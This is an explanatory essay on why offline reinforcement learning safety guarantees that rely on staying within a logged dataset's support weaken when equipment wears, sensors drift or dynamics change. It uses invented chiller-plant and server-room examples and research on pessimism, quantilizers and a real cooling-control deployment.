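# Safety arguments from a fixed training dataset when the world changes

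## Why would staying close to past data make a policy safe?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An algorithm learns a policy, meaning a rule that chooses an action in each state, from a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes, without trying any actions itself. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where this matters, because trial and error there is expensive or dangerous.

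Nobody tests the policy while it is learning, so anyone who wants to deploy it needs another reason to trust it. A common one is the support-based safety argument: nothing bad happened in the log, and the policy keeps to the situations and actions in the log, so nothing bad will happen now. The argument has mathematical support, but it depends on the assumption that the world still behaves as it did when the log was new. Machines wear out, seasons change and people form new habits. We need to understand how the argument works when nothing changes before we can find where such changes do damage.

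### A chiller plant as a decision process

An imaginary office building has two chillers, which make cold water for air-conditioning. All figures for this building are invented. Every 15 minutes a controller reads the outdoor temperature, the water temperature and the building's demand for cooling, and decides how many chillers to run and how cold to make the water. The owner wants to use little electricity, but the water must not freeze inside a chiller or get so warm that the server room overheats.

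The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- the possible states, here the combinations of readings;
- the possible actions;
- a reward for each step, here the electricity used with a minus sign in front;
- the dynamics, which are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action;
- a distribution of starting states;
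- a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

The Markov assumption is that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next one. Real controllers rarely have that much information. A chiller's sensors, for instance, do not measure the scale building up inside its tubes. Prudencio and colleagues note that most work on offline learning nonetheless treats observations as if they were full states.

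Suppose the log holds 10,000 decisions, a little over 100 days' worth. Human operators made some of them and an old rule-based controller made the rest. The operators and the controller together form the behaviour policy, the source of the logged decisions. Each record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The log doesn't record what would have happened if a different action had been taken.

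### Support and coverage

The support of the data is the set of state-action pairs that the data-collecting process visits with probability above zero. Coverage is the degree to which the data represent what a particular new policy would encounter. The usual measure is the concentrability ratio, which is the share of time the new policy spends at a given pair divided by that pair's share of the data. The table gives this ratio for three water temperatures that a controller might choose on a hot afternoon.

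| Choice on a hot afternoon | Share of the data | Share under the new policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C water | 8% (800 records) | 4% | 0.5 |
| 9 °C water | 0.5% (50 records) | 5% | 10 |
| 11 °C water | 0 | 0.01% | infinite |

The new policy uses 9 °C water ten times as often as the operators did. In 10,000 decisions it would make that choice 500 times, based on only 50 records. It would choose 11 °C water only three or four times a year, but the log has no record of that choice, and even the most careful use of the other records can't make up for that.

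The concentrability coefficient C is the largest ratio over all pairs, so here it is infinite. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) define it for the best possible policy, so C is 1 when the data come from that policy itself and large when the data mostly cover other things. In their bound for a pessimistic algorithm, the main error term grows with the square root of C/N, where N is the number of records. A coefficient of 10 therefore needs ten times as many records as a coefficient of 1 to keep that term the same size. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of theoretical guarantees, Steier (2025) writes that consistent improvement is impossible with an infinite coefficient unless further assumptions are made. Steier also stresses that the behaviour policy determines an offline learner's coverage,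 which the learner cannot improve.

Coverage can get worse even if nobody changes how they act. Kumar and colleagues give the example of starting states that differ between data collection and deployment. C then rises above 1, even though the recorded expert chose the right action every time.

The support is a property of the process that produced the data, and the log is only a sample from that process. If a pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the records are independent, there is a 37% chance that a log of 10,000 records will not contain it. The learner therefore has to guess which of the pairs missing from the log are in the support.

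### Pessimism, and how tightly to hold the policy

An ordinary learning algorithm fills gaps in the log with guesses, then picks the actions with the highest guessed values, which are often the ones it has overrated. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low values to actions with little data so that the learned policy avoids them. One simple version subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records for a state-action pair. In the chiller example, the penalty for 9 °C water is four times that for 7 °C water, because the log has 50 records for 9 °C and 800 for 7 °C. A pair with no records gets the lowest possible value.

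Other algorithms restrict the choice of actions directly. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sort these restrictions by what they hold fixed:

- A density constraint keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to those of the behaviour policy. The operators chose 7 °C water sixteen times as often as 9 °C, so the new policy has to stay near that proportion, even if 9 °C is better.
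- A support constraint allows any action to which the behaviour policy gives more than a threshold probability. The new policy may choose 9 °C water every time.
- A sample constraint allows only actions that the log actually contains for the state in question.

Density constraints tie the new policy to the average quality of the old one. Sample constraints avoid guesswork but rule out any better action that the operators did not take. The support constraint is the least restrictive, but it needs an accurate model of the behaviour policy. Mao and colleagues consider such a model hard to build, because real data have many dimensions and often several separate clusters of typical behaviour. This matters for safety because an error in the model can make the constraint allow an action that nobody ever took.

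### The argument in its clearest form

All three constraints deal with one action at a time, but a claim about safety has to cover whole runs. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) address this gap in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They found that standard offline algorithms often learned good and safe behaviour even when the rewards in the data were replaced with useless ones. Their explanation is that pessimism by itself gives a policy an incentive, which they call the survival instinct, to stay within the data's support in the long run.

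In formal terms, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote into it:

> maximise the expected discounted reward,
> subject to: expected discounted number of steps outside the support ≤ 0.

The number of steps outside the data's support cannot be negative, so the constraint means that the policy must never leave the support. The proof uses the fact that the data determine the reward only inside the support. An algorithm is pessimistic, in this proof, if its policy does almost as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that agrees with the data. One of those functions heavily penalizes each step outside the support, so only a policy that rarely leaves the support can do well enough under it. Li and colleagues prove that several existing algorithms are pessimistic in this sense.

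Their main theorem then limits the chance of ever leaving the support:

> (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the policy has left the support by step t) ≤ ι

Here ι is a small number that shrinks towards zero as the pessimism and the dataset grow. The left-hand side is a weighted average of the chance of having left, with most of the weight on early steps and γ determining how long a period it covers. Because the chance of having left can only rise with time, the theorem implies that the chance of leaving by step T is at most ι/γᵀ. With ι = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the value in most of the paper's experiments, the limit for the chiller plant and its 15-minute steps is 2.7% after 25 hours and 20% after 75 hours. Within five days it passes 100% and no longer rules anything out. So even in a world that never changes, this guarantee lasts only days unless the designers choose a γ much closer to 1 or achieve a far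 smaller ι.

A corollary of the theorem is that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data's support, then the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. According to Li and colleagues, engineers can meet the condition on the data by deleting unsafe states from the log afterwards, so the operators need not have been careful all the time.

### Why copying the operators is not enough

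If the operators kept the plant safe, a simpler plan would be to imitate them. Behaviour cloning does this by learning to choose each action as often as the log shows the operators choosing it in that state. Its weakness is that logs are incomplete.

Suppose the engineers have deleted every record with water above 12 °C. At 11 °C, the remaining log contains two choices. Starting the second chiller always brought the temperature down. Continuing with one chiller saved electricity, but one time in ten the water then passed 12 °C and an operator had to intervene manually. Both choices are within the support. A clone continues with one chiller as often as the operators did, but its data no longer includes their interventions. If this creates a 1% risk of leaving the support at each step, the chance of leaving within 100 steps is 63%.

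A pessimistic algorithm treats the same records differently. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere and the algorithm assigns a value of −100 to anything outside the support. With γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth at most 0.99 × 0.1 × (−100) = −9.9. Starting the second chiller is worth 0 if the plant can stay inside the support from there, so the algorithm chooses it, even though both actions earn the same reward. The policy also avoids earlier actions that lead to a state where carrying on is the only option, because those actions are worth about −9.8.

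Li and colleagues demonstrate this in a small grid world where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava, and where the recorded runs ended early if the agent touched lava. The cloned policy failed, but the pessimistic algorithm reached the key, even with wrong rewards. Cloning gives the same protection only under a stronger condition, for example that all recorded runs are complete, with no interventions or timeouts. Few logs from a plant with human operators would meet this condition.

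### What the experiments found

The researchers trained around 16,000 policies in simulation, using the true rewards and three kinds of wrong ones: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. One task was the hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of 1,000, for ATAC, one of the algorithms covered by the proofs. The "medium" data come from a moderately good controller and the "random" data from one that acts at random.

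| Policy | Medium data | Random data |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 457 | 22 |
| Behaviour cloning | 541 | 93 |
| ATAC, true reward | 808 | 79 |
| ATAC, true reward, falls deleted from the data | 840 | 567 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 1,000 | 714 |
| ATAC, random reward | 999 | 553 |
| ATAC, reversed reward | 998 | 959 |

A robot trained on episodes averaging 22 steps, with a reward that favoured the opposite of the task, stayed up for 959 steps. This is strong evidence that something other than the reward keeps it upright. The fourth row should be read with some caution, though, because Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls in all the runs with wrong rewards but kept them in the ordinary run with the true reward. On the random data, this deletion alone raises ATAC from 79 steps to 567. When the data include falls, a fallen robot is inside the data's support, and a policy can stay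 there by lying on the floor. Much of the protection therefore comes from cleaning the data correctly.

The effect also depends on the algorithm. CQL, a popular method that the proofs do not cover, lasted only 105 steps when trained with zero reward on medium data for a two-legged walker, while the behaviour policy lasted 840. With the true reward and the falls deleted from the data, CQL still lasted only 130 steps. Staying inside the support also does not help performance when the support includes both good and bad behaviour. On one dataset for a simulated running robot that cannot fall, ATAC's score dropped from 92 with the true reward to 46 with zero reward.

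For most of the algorithms, the team also tried up to four settings per dataset, most of which controlled the degree of pessimism. They ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the best setting. A building operator who is not allowed to experiment on the plant would have to choose the degree of pessimism without such tests.

The most direct test of the corollary used 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with explicit safety costs. Li and colleagues deleted every step that had incurred a cost and trained on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks, and PSPI, a related algorithm, did so on six. The best specialised safe-learning method for each task, trained on the full data, did so on seven. This result, which they call preliminary, is respectable for such a crude filter but falls well short of "only safe states". The limit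 allows a total cost of about 34 per run, and on the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. They suspect that safe behaviour is hard to learn from those datasets, since other methods struggled with them too.

### A method that starts from safe data

More recent work makes the safety of the data an explicit assumption. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, point out that the usual constraints of offline learning do not imply safety, because nothing in the standard set-up excludes unsafe states from the dataset. They require a behaviour policy that stays within a safe set of states. It can be a hand-made controller or a model fitted to a log of safe runs. The algorithm estimates a long-run value Q(s, a) for each pair and penalises departures from the behaviour policy. Where the actions are discrete, the final policy gives each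 one a probability proportional to

> b(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where b is the behaviour policy with a little extra probability spread evenly over all actions, and λ sets how strongly the algorithm holds to it. The constraint is soft. If an action that the operators never took has a 1% share in b, and the algorithm overrates it by 2λ compared with the alternatives, its share in the final policy rises to about 7%.

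Lim and colleagues caution that a behaviour policy fitted to a safe dataset "does not strictly guarantee safety during rollouts" (when the policy is run), because the fitted model can give some probability to states outside the dataset. They therefore use the model only as a constraint during learning.

Their experiments use two small tasks, a four-by-four grid with holes and a cart that balances a pole, where a tilt of more than 9° counts as unsafe. Among policies with a perfect score on the pole task, theirs kept the pole closest to upright. In the two most restricted versions of the task, the method became overcautious and scored poorly, which they attribute to an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy.

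### The premises

Put together, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. **The recorded states were safe.** Someone has to define "unsafe" and remove every instance from the log. The hopper shows what a recorded fall can do. Damage that no sensor registered stays in the data as if it were normal operation.
2. **A policy that stays inside the support exists.** If every recorded choice at 11 °C had carried some risk of passing 12 °C, no amount of pessimism would produce a safe one. The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and ignores the difficulty of finding it.
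3. **The estimate of the support is correct.** This gets harder as the number of settings grows. Mao and colleagues approximate the support by small balls around the recorded actions. In their theorem, halving the radius raises the number of records required at a given state by a factor of at least 2 for each dimension of the action, which makes 64 for a plant with six settings.
4. **The dynamics are unchanged.** This is the assumption of stationarity: the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes. In the proof of Li and colleagues, one and the same set of transition probabilities generates the log and governs the deployed policy.
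5. **Sensor readings mean what they meant.** The policy works from readings. If a thermometer starts to read one degree low, water at 12 °C appears in the controller's input as a familiar 11 °C.

Engineers can check before deployment whether the recorded states are safe and whether the estimate of the support is accurate, and what they find remains valid because the log is finished. The premises about the dynamics and the meaning of the readings can hold on the day of training and fail a year later, even if nobody changes the log or the policy. It can also become impossible for any policy to stay inside the support. In a summer hotter than any in the log, the plant enters states outside the support whatever the controller does.

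## How exactly does a changing world break the argument?

The guarantee of Li and colleagues depends on the same transition probabilities, P, applying both when the log was recorded and after deployment. If they have changed to P′ by the time the policy starts work, the plant may enter states that the log does not contain, or a recorded choice may have new consequences. If the sensors have changed, the policy may act on a state that the plant is not in.

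### The plant enters unrecorded states

A policy that stays inside the support chooses actions that, under P, lead only to recorded states. Under P′, the same actions may lead outside the support with some probability ε at each step, so the chance of leaving within T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.001 and the chiller plant's 96 steps a day, the chance of leaving is 9% within a day and 49% within a week.

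Pessimism doesn't help once the plant is in a state without records, because every action there gets the same lowest value. An algorithm that stores its values in a table has to break the tie arbitrarily. A neural network will still rank the actions, but only by extrapolating from other states.

An unrecorded state may still be safe. The chillers may cope well with a day two degrees hotter than any in the log, but the log contains no evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the manufacturer's specifications. Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs "covariate shift".

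### Recorded choices have new outcomes

Suppose that a second controller runs the fans in the building's server room and acts every five minutes. When engineers collected its log, each step carried a 0.00001 chance that a server would overheat. Since then dust has settled inside the servers, where no sensor measures it, and the chance has risen to 0.001. The room temperature, the computing load and the fan speeds all stay within their recorded ranges, and the policy keeps making choices that the operators made. A day has 288 steps, so the daily risk is

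> before the dust: 1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.3%
> after the dust: 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁸⁸ ≈ 25%

The average time between overheatings falls from almost a year to three and a half days. Every state-action pair in which the policy makes a decision is still in the support, and the concentrability ratios have not changed. The policy leaves the support only in the step that overheats a server, which is too late to prevent the overheating. This kind of change, in which the same input leads to different results, is called concept shift.

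The clean log was also weaker evidence than it looked, even before the world changed. A log of 10,000 steps, about five weeks' worth, had a 90% chance of containing no overheating. With 95% confidence, a clean log of that length rules out only risks above roughly 0.0003 per step, or 8% per day, which is almost 30 times the true daily risk.

### The policy acts on the wrong state

A policy chooses its action from a reading of the state, but the consequences depend on the true state. The support-based argument holds only if the true state and the action appear together in the dataset, and the policy can only ensure that the reading and the action do.

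If the coldest water in the chiller log is 4 °C and the thermometer now reads three degrees too high, a controller with a 4 °C target will cool the water until the thermometer shows 4 °C. The true temperature is then 1 °C, close to freezing and colder than the operators ever allowed. The error is hard to notice because the controller keeps bringing the reading back to its target, so the readings look normal while the water is three degrees too cold.

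The physics of the plant may be unchanged, so correcting the reading would make the old data valid again. In the server room, the readings are already correct, but the data are out of date.

### What a check on familiar inputs can catch

An obvious safeguard is to compare each reading and action with the log and raise an alarm when the combination looks unfamiliar.

| What has gone wrong | Is the reading-action pair in the support? | Is the true pair in the support? | Does the true pair have its old outcomes? |
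|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded state | No | No | The log cannot show this |
| New outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrong reading | Often yes | Perhaps not | Possibly |

Such a check can reliably catch only the unrecorded states, and only if the sensors measure what is new about them and the estimate of the support is good.

A check that uses only the current reading and action cannot detect the dust in the server room before a server overheats. Until then, readings and actions have the same distribution as they did without the dust, so the alarm goes off just as often. A more accurate model of the inputs would not help, because the dust changes the outcomes, which the check does not use.

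Real changes often leave some sign in the inputs. A fouled chiller may let the water warm up more often, and a check that looks at many inputs together may detect that warm states take up a larger share of the day. A broken thermometer may show −40 °C. But nothing guarantees that such a sign will appear before the damage, or at all.

### How much harm a slow change can do

If the world changes only a little at a time, one might expect the old guarantee to weaken only a little. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, worked out how far that is true. They divide time into episodes, for example days. The dynamics and rewards stay fixed within an episode and may differ between one episode and the next. Their Theorem 1 limits the change in a fixed policy's performance:

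> |ρ(π, k) − ρ(π, k + δ)| ≤ L · δ
> where L = γ · Rₘₐₓ · εₚ / (1 − γ)² + εᵣ / (1 − γ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the policy, k is the number of an episode, and δ is how many episodes later we look.
- ρ(π, k) is the performance of π in episode k, meaning the expected discounted sum of its rewards.
- γ is the discount factor, and Rₘₐₓ is the largest size a reward can have, positive or negative.
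- εₚ limits the change in dynamics. For any state and action, add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states from one episode to the next. The sum is never more than εₚ.
- εᵣ limits the change in the expected reward of any state and action from one episode to the next.
- L is the most that performance can change per episode.

The proof compares neighbouring episodes and adds up the differences. A change in rewards counts once per step, and with discounting there are effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps, so εᵣ is multiplied by this factor. A change in dynamics has a larger effect because a different transition at one step also changes the plant's state at all later steps, so εₚ is divided by (1 − γ)².

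Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards stay fixed between −1 and 1, and εₚ = 0.001, a tiny change that moves at most 0.0005 of the probability from some next states to others. Then L is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. Performance can only lie between −100 and 100, so after 20 episodes the bound allows a loss of 198 out of a possible 200, and from the next episode on it no longer rules out any possible loss. If an episode lasts a day, this takes three weeks. Chandak and colleagues conclude more generally that unless the limits on change are so small that the problem is practically stationary, performance can still fluctuate wildly from one episode to the next.

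The bound is described as tight because one example meets it exactly. In the example, the agent has one action, which at first always earns a reward of 1. In the next episode it earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, an average of 0.8. The loss is therefore 0.2, which is the most the bound allows. However, the example sets γ to 0, which removes the dynamics term, so it tests only the reward term.

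A small calculation suggests that the dynamics term is also fairly close to the actual loss. In this example, a machine receives a reward of 1 per step while it works and −1 per step forever once it has broken. At first it never breaks, and with γ = 0.99 its performance is 100. A dynamics change of 0.001 gives it a 0.0005 chance of breaking at each step, which lowers its performance to 90.6. That is a loss of 9.4, compared with a bound of 9.9. After 20 such changes the loss is 99.5, about half the bound. The bound is therefore too pessimistic for this machine over longer periods, but the machine still loses almost all of its original performance.

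Performance is an average of rewards, but a safety case is usually about the chance of an accident, which has a simpler limit. If the next-state probabilities change by at most εₚ, the chance of any given event within T steps changes by at most T · εₚ / 2. In the server room, εₚ is 0.00198 and T is 288, so the daily risk could rise by up to 28.5 percentage points. It rose by 24.7 points, so the overheating example is close to the worst case for a change of that size.

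### Why there has to be some limit on change

If the world can change without limit, the log cannot support a guarantee. Two buildings could have identical histories up to tonight but differ from tomorrow. In one, the settings that kept the servers cool will continue to work, while in the other they will overheat the servers and some other setting will keep them cool. An algorithm that learns from the logs receives the same data in both buildings and returns the same policy, which will fail in at least one of them. A longer log would not help, since the histories are identical however far back they go. Chandak and colleagues note that if the environment can change arbitrarily, future performance can take any possible value, whatever the data from past episodes.

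They define safety relative to an existing trusted policy. A new policy is safe if, with a chosen probability such as 95%, it performs no worse than that policy in a given future episode. An algorithm can always meet this requirement by never changing the policy. That's reasonable when deciding whether to replace a doctor's prescription, but it doesn't help in the server room, where the trusted policy has itself become dangerous.

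Because the bound in Theorem 1 is so large, Chandak and colleagues do not rely on slowly changing dynamics. They assume instead that performance itself follows a smooth trend:

> performance of π in episode i = φ(i) · w + ξᵢ

Here φ(i) is a fixed list of functions of the episode number, such as sine and cosine waves of different lengths. Each policy has its own weights w, which set how much of each function to add. The last term, ξᵢ, is random noise that averages zero and is independent between episodes. Stationarity is the special case in which φ is the constant 1, so the trend is a flat line. SPIN, their algorithm for updating a policy, fits the trend to past episodes and extends it into the future.

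They consider the assumption plausible for the effect of a treatment on a patient or for a robot whose motor friction or battery slowly gets worse. It fails when performance jumps, as in their examples of a robot that is damaged, gets new sensors or has to do a completely new task. Since the list of functions has a fixed length while the number of episodes keeps growing, the trend must also follow one overall pattern, such as a yearly cycle, for as long as the system runs. Engineers can test whether the curve fits past data, but they can't test whether a part such as a compressor will suddenly crack.

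To estimate how a new policy would have done in past episodes, their method also assumes that the behaviour policy gave every action in every state more than some minimum probability. In a plant, that includes the dangerous actions. This is hard to reconcile with the support-based argument, which relies on a log in which operators never took those actions.

The experiments also show that slow change can cause harm. Chandak and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose user's interests follow a seasonal cycle, and tested an ordinary safe-update algorithm that assumes stationarity. The algorithm was meant to perform worse than the existing policy at most 5% of the time. It never did worse when interests stayed fixed, but it did worse 19.8% of the time at the slowest of three speeds of change, 15.3% at the middle speed, and 11.9% at the fastest. Faster change made the performance estimates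 noisier, so the algorithm kept the old policy more often. Under slow change, the estimates were less noisy but still wrong, so it more often switched to a worse policy. This is a simulation with one kind of cycle, and the pattern depends on the algorithm keeping the old policy when its estimates are too uncertain. A support-constrained policy that never updates doesn't have this safeguard.

### Does staying close to past behaviour help?

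Even if nobody can limit how the world changes, engineers can limit how far the policy departs from what the operators did. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. This is meant to keep some of the benefit of optimising while avoiding the strange solutions that turn up when the utility function leaves out something people care about.

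Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) a hidden cost that is never negative. The top fraction has a total probability of q under D. To make its probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides them by q, and all other actions get zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever is left over, which is no more than D(a)/q. Hence

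> Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q for every action a

Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

> Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. In terms of coverage, the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the operators to take any given action, so it never takes an action that has zero probability under D.

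A penalty for unusual actions doesn't give the same protection. Carey points out in a forum post, *When to use quantilization*, that agents which maximise a mixture of utility and closeness to the base distribution tend to settle on one fixed action, so if that action does huge hidden harm, they cause that harm every time.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Suppose half of the operators' actions have a hidden benefit of 100, the other half have a hidden cost of 100, and the harmful half score slightly higher on the measure used to rank actions. The operators' hidden effects average to zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

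Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading reward, such as a version of the hopper task that gave points for leaning forward. Quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did clearly better on the hopper task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. So limiting how far a policy departs from the behavior it imitates protects against a bad objective in an unchanging world, but doesn't reliably improve on imitation.

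When the world changes, the inequality still holds, because it is only arithmetic, but the base cost on its right-hand side goes out of date. Suppose one action is a whole day of fan settings in the server room, and its cost is the chance of overheating that day. Before the dust, the operators' way of running the fans gave a 0.29% chance of overheating, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 had a limit of 2.9%. After the dust, the same habits give a 25% chance, and the limit becomes 250%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing. An engineer who still relies on the 2.9% limit is using a base cost from before the dust. Even raising q to 1 does not solve the problem, because the quantilizer then copies the recorded operators perfectly and still overheats a server on one day in four.

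Real operators might do better, because they could hear a struggling fan or open a cabinet and find the dust. But the base distribution contains only what they did when the servers were clean.

The limit is still useful as a comparison, because it guarantees that the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as dangerous as the old behaviour would be today. If someone measures how dangerous the old behaviour is today, the limit becomes absolute again. But it applies only to a single choice. If the quantilizer chooses anew at every step, the caps on the probabilities multiply, and over T steps a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as under the base distribution. Even with q = 0.99, which keeps the quantilizer very close to the operators' behaviour, that factor is about 18 over 288 steps. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

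Participants in a forum discussion under the post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* also considered whether a quantilizer keeps a system in familiar situations. One doubted that it would, because unfamiliar actions far outnumber familiar ones, so most of the top few per cent could still be unfamiliar. Another replied that the top few per cent are drawn from the base distribution, which consists mostly of familiar actions. Sampling from it should therefore keep the situation familiar, provided that the quantilizer's own actions are the main possible source of change. As an example of when this might be so, the second participant described a world with only one powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), where only that system's actions could change things enough to matter, but did not claim that these assumptions were entirely reasonable.

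The argument depends on the proviso, and the building does not meet it. Limiting how far a controller departs from past behaviour can reduce the changes it causes itself, such as chillers wearing out faster because of how it runs them. But dust collects and summers get hotter whichever actions the controller samples.

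## What happens as equipment wears and sensors drift?

Real cooling plants have problems similar to the dust in the server room. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane ran two chiller plants with a learned controller. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

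Until then, both plants had followed fixed rules written by engineers. For three months at each site, the learned controller, BCOOLER, alternated daily with these rules so that each ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays. The team discarded data from the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

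### How BCOOLER chose its settings

Every five minutes BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose settings such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, because that choice has effects for hours. The rest took four steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which obey 59 fixed limits on the settings themselves.
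2. For each combination, have ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the extreme values of the measurements that have limits, such as the warmest the supply water will get. There were 24 such limits.
3. Discard every combination whose predictions come too close to a limit.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement between the networks.

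The rule in the third step, for an upper limit u, is

> keep the action only if μ + α · σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction of the ten networks, σ is their standard deviation, and α was 1. If the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.6 °F, BCOOLER keeps the action when σ is 0.3 and discards it when σ is 0.6.

This is a form of pessimism, since the networks' predictions tend to differ for actions with few records. But if a chiller has lost capacity since most of the data was collected, all ten networks have been trained on the same outdated records, so σ can stay small while μ is wrong. Luo and colleagues state that the filter keeps the plant within its limits only if the prediction model is correct. In practice, BCOOLER met the limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some of the violations happened because the team had set limits too tight for either controller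 to meet.

### Why the old log was not enough

The log held less than a year of data from the old rules, which were deterministic, so many settings never changed. Networks trained on this log predicted the plant's behaviour well, but their predictions barely changed when engineers altered the settings in the input. The networks had learned to predict from the state alone, which made them good enough for forecasting but useless for choosing between actions.

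A log from a behaviour policy that always takes the same action in a given state is also a poor basis for a support-based safety argument. The support contains only that action in each state, so a policy that stays inside it has to copy the behaviour policy, and any saving has to come from actions outside the support.

The engineers gave each group of predictions its own small set of inputs and tested the networks against known relationships, such as two chillers using more energy than one when the load is low. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affects energy use. The team therefore trained only on BCOOLER's own data, even though the old rules had produced about ten times as much. BCOOLER's data were more varied, partly because in 5% of its decisions it tried a promising action that the networks disagreed about.

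Luo and colleagues' system retrained every day on all the data collected so far, although a full day of operation adds only about 300 records. Training on its own data probably had a second benefit, which Luo and colleagues do not discuss. Those records were recent, so they described the machines in roughly their current condition.

A system that explores and retrains daily can't rely on a fixed log for its safety. BCOOLER relied instead on the limits, the building's own control system and the old rules. The control system ran its own checks and could modify an action before passing it to the equipment. The old rules took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and Trane then had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume.

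### Fouling, drift and new software

Luo and colleagues give three examples of how such a plant changes:

- Mineral scale, biofilms, dirt and corrosion build up on the heat exchangers. A chiller loses capacity and efficiency over months to years, then recovers immediately when someone cleans it.
- Temperature sensors drift away from their calibration. When a technician recalibrates them, the readings jump.
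- The software that turns the agent's settings into commands for the equipment can change. Engineers revised it several times during the live experiment.

As equipment fouls, the choices recorded in the log start to have different outcomes. A single chiller that kept the water cold on a warm afternoon in the log may let it warm up on an identical afternoon two years later. A software revision can have the same effect overnight, with no change in the machinery, because the same number in the action column then stands for a different command.

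The team could check for sensor drift when only one chiller was running. The thermometer at its outlet and the one in the shared supply pipe then measured almost the same water, so they should have agreed, but often they didn't. In one example, the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe. The 45 °F limit applied to the pipe, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced a pipe reading of exactly 45 °F and saved energy.

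Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement that BCOOLER discovered, and it is one if the pipe thermometer is right. But we can't tell which thermometer is wrong just because the two disagree. If the pipe thermometer is wrong, the water really is at 47 °F, and the controller has learned to exceed the limit without any violation appearing in the log.

The learned correction also becomes an error as soon as somebody fixes the chiller's thermometer. A request for 47 °F then produces 47 °F water, two degrees over the limit. Daily retraining would remove the error only gradually if the model simply learns the average gap between the thermometers. With 30 days of data from before the repair, its estimate of the gap would still be 2 × 30/40 = 1.5 °F after ten days of new data, and 1 °F after 30 days. Networks that receive both current readings as inputs could adjust faster, but a controller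 that never retrains could not learn from the new data.

### Why maintenance is an abrupt change

Wear is usually slow enough that small updates might keep up with it, but maintenance reverses months of wear in an afternoon. In Theorem 1 of Chandak and colleagues, the bound εₚ must be at least as large as the biggest change in dynamics between any two neighbouring episodes, so the change caused by maintenance determines εₚ for the whole year.

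Suppose fouling changes the imaginary plant's dynamics by 0.0005 a day, always in the same direction, and a technician cleans the chillers after 200 days. The cleaning reverses the accumulated change of 0.1 in a single day. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the loss from one day to the next rises from about 5 to 990. Performance can vary by at most 200, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the day after the cleaning.

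Cleaning a machine often improves safety, but the policy learned its choices when the machine behaved differently. On a mild day, two fouled chillers may run steadily, while two clean ones may produce more cooling than the building needs and keep switching on and off. Trane wanted to prevent frequent switching, and one of the limits in the live experiment allowed a chiller to turn on or off at most once every two hours.

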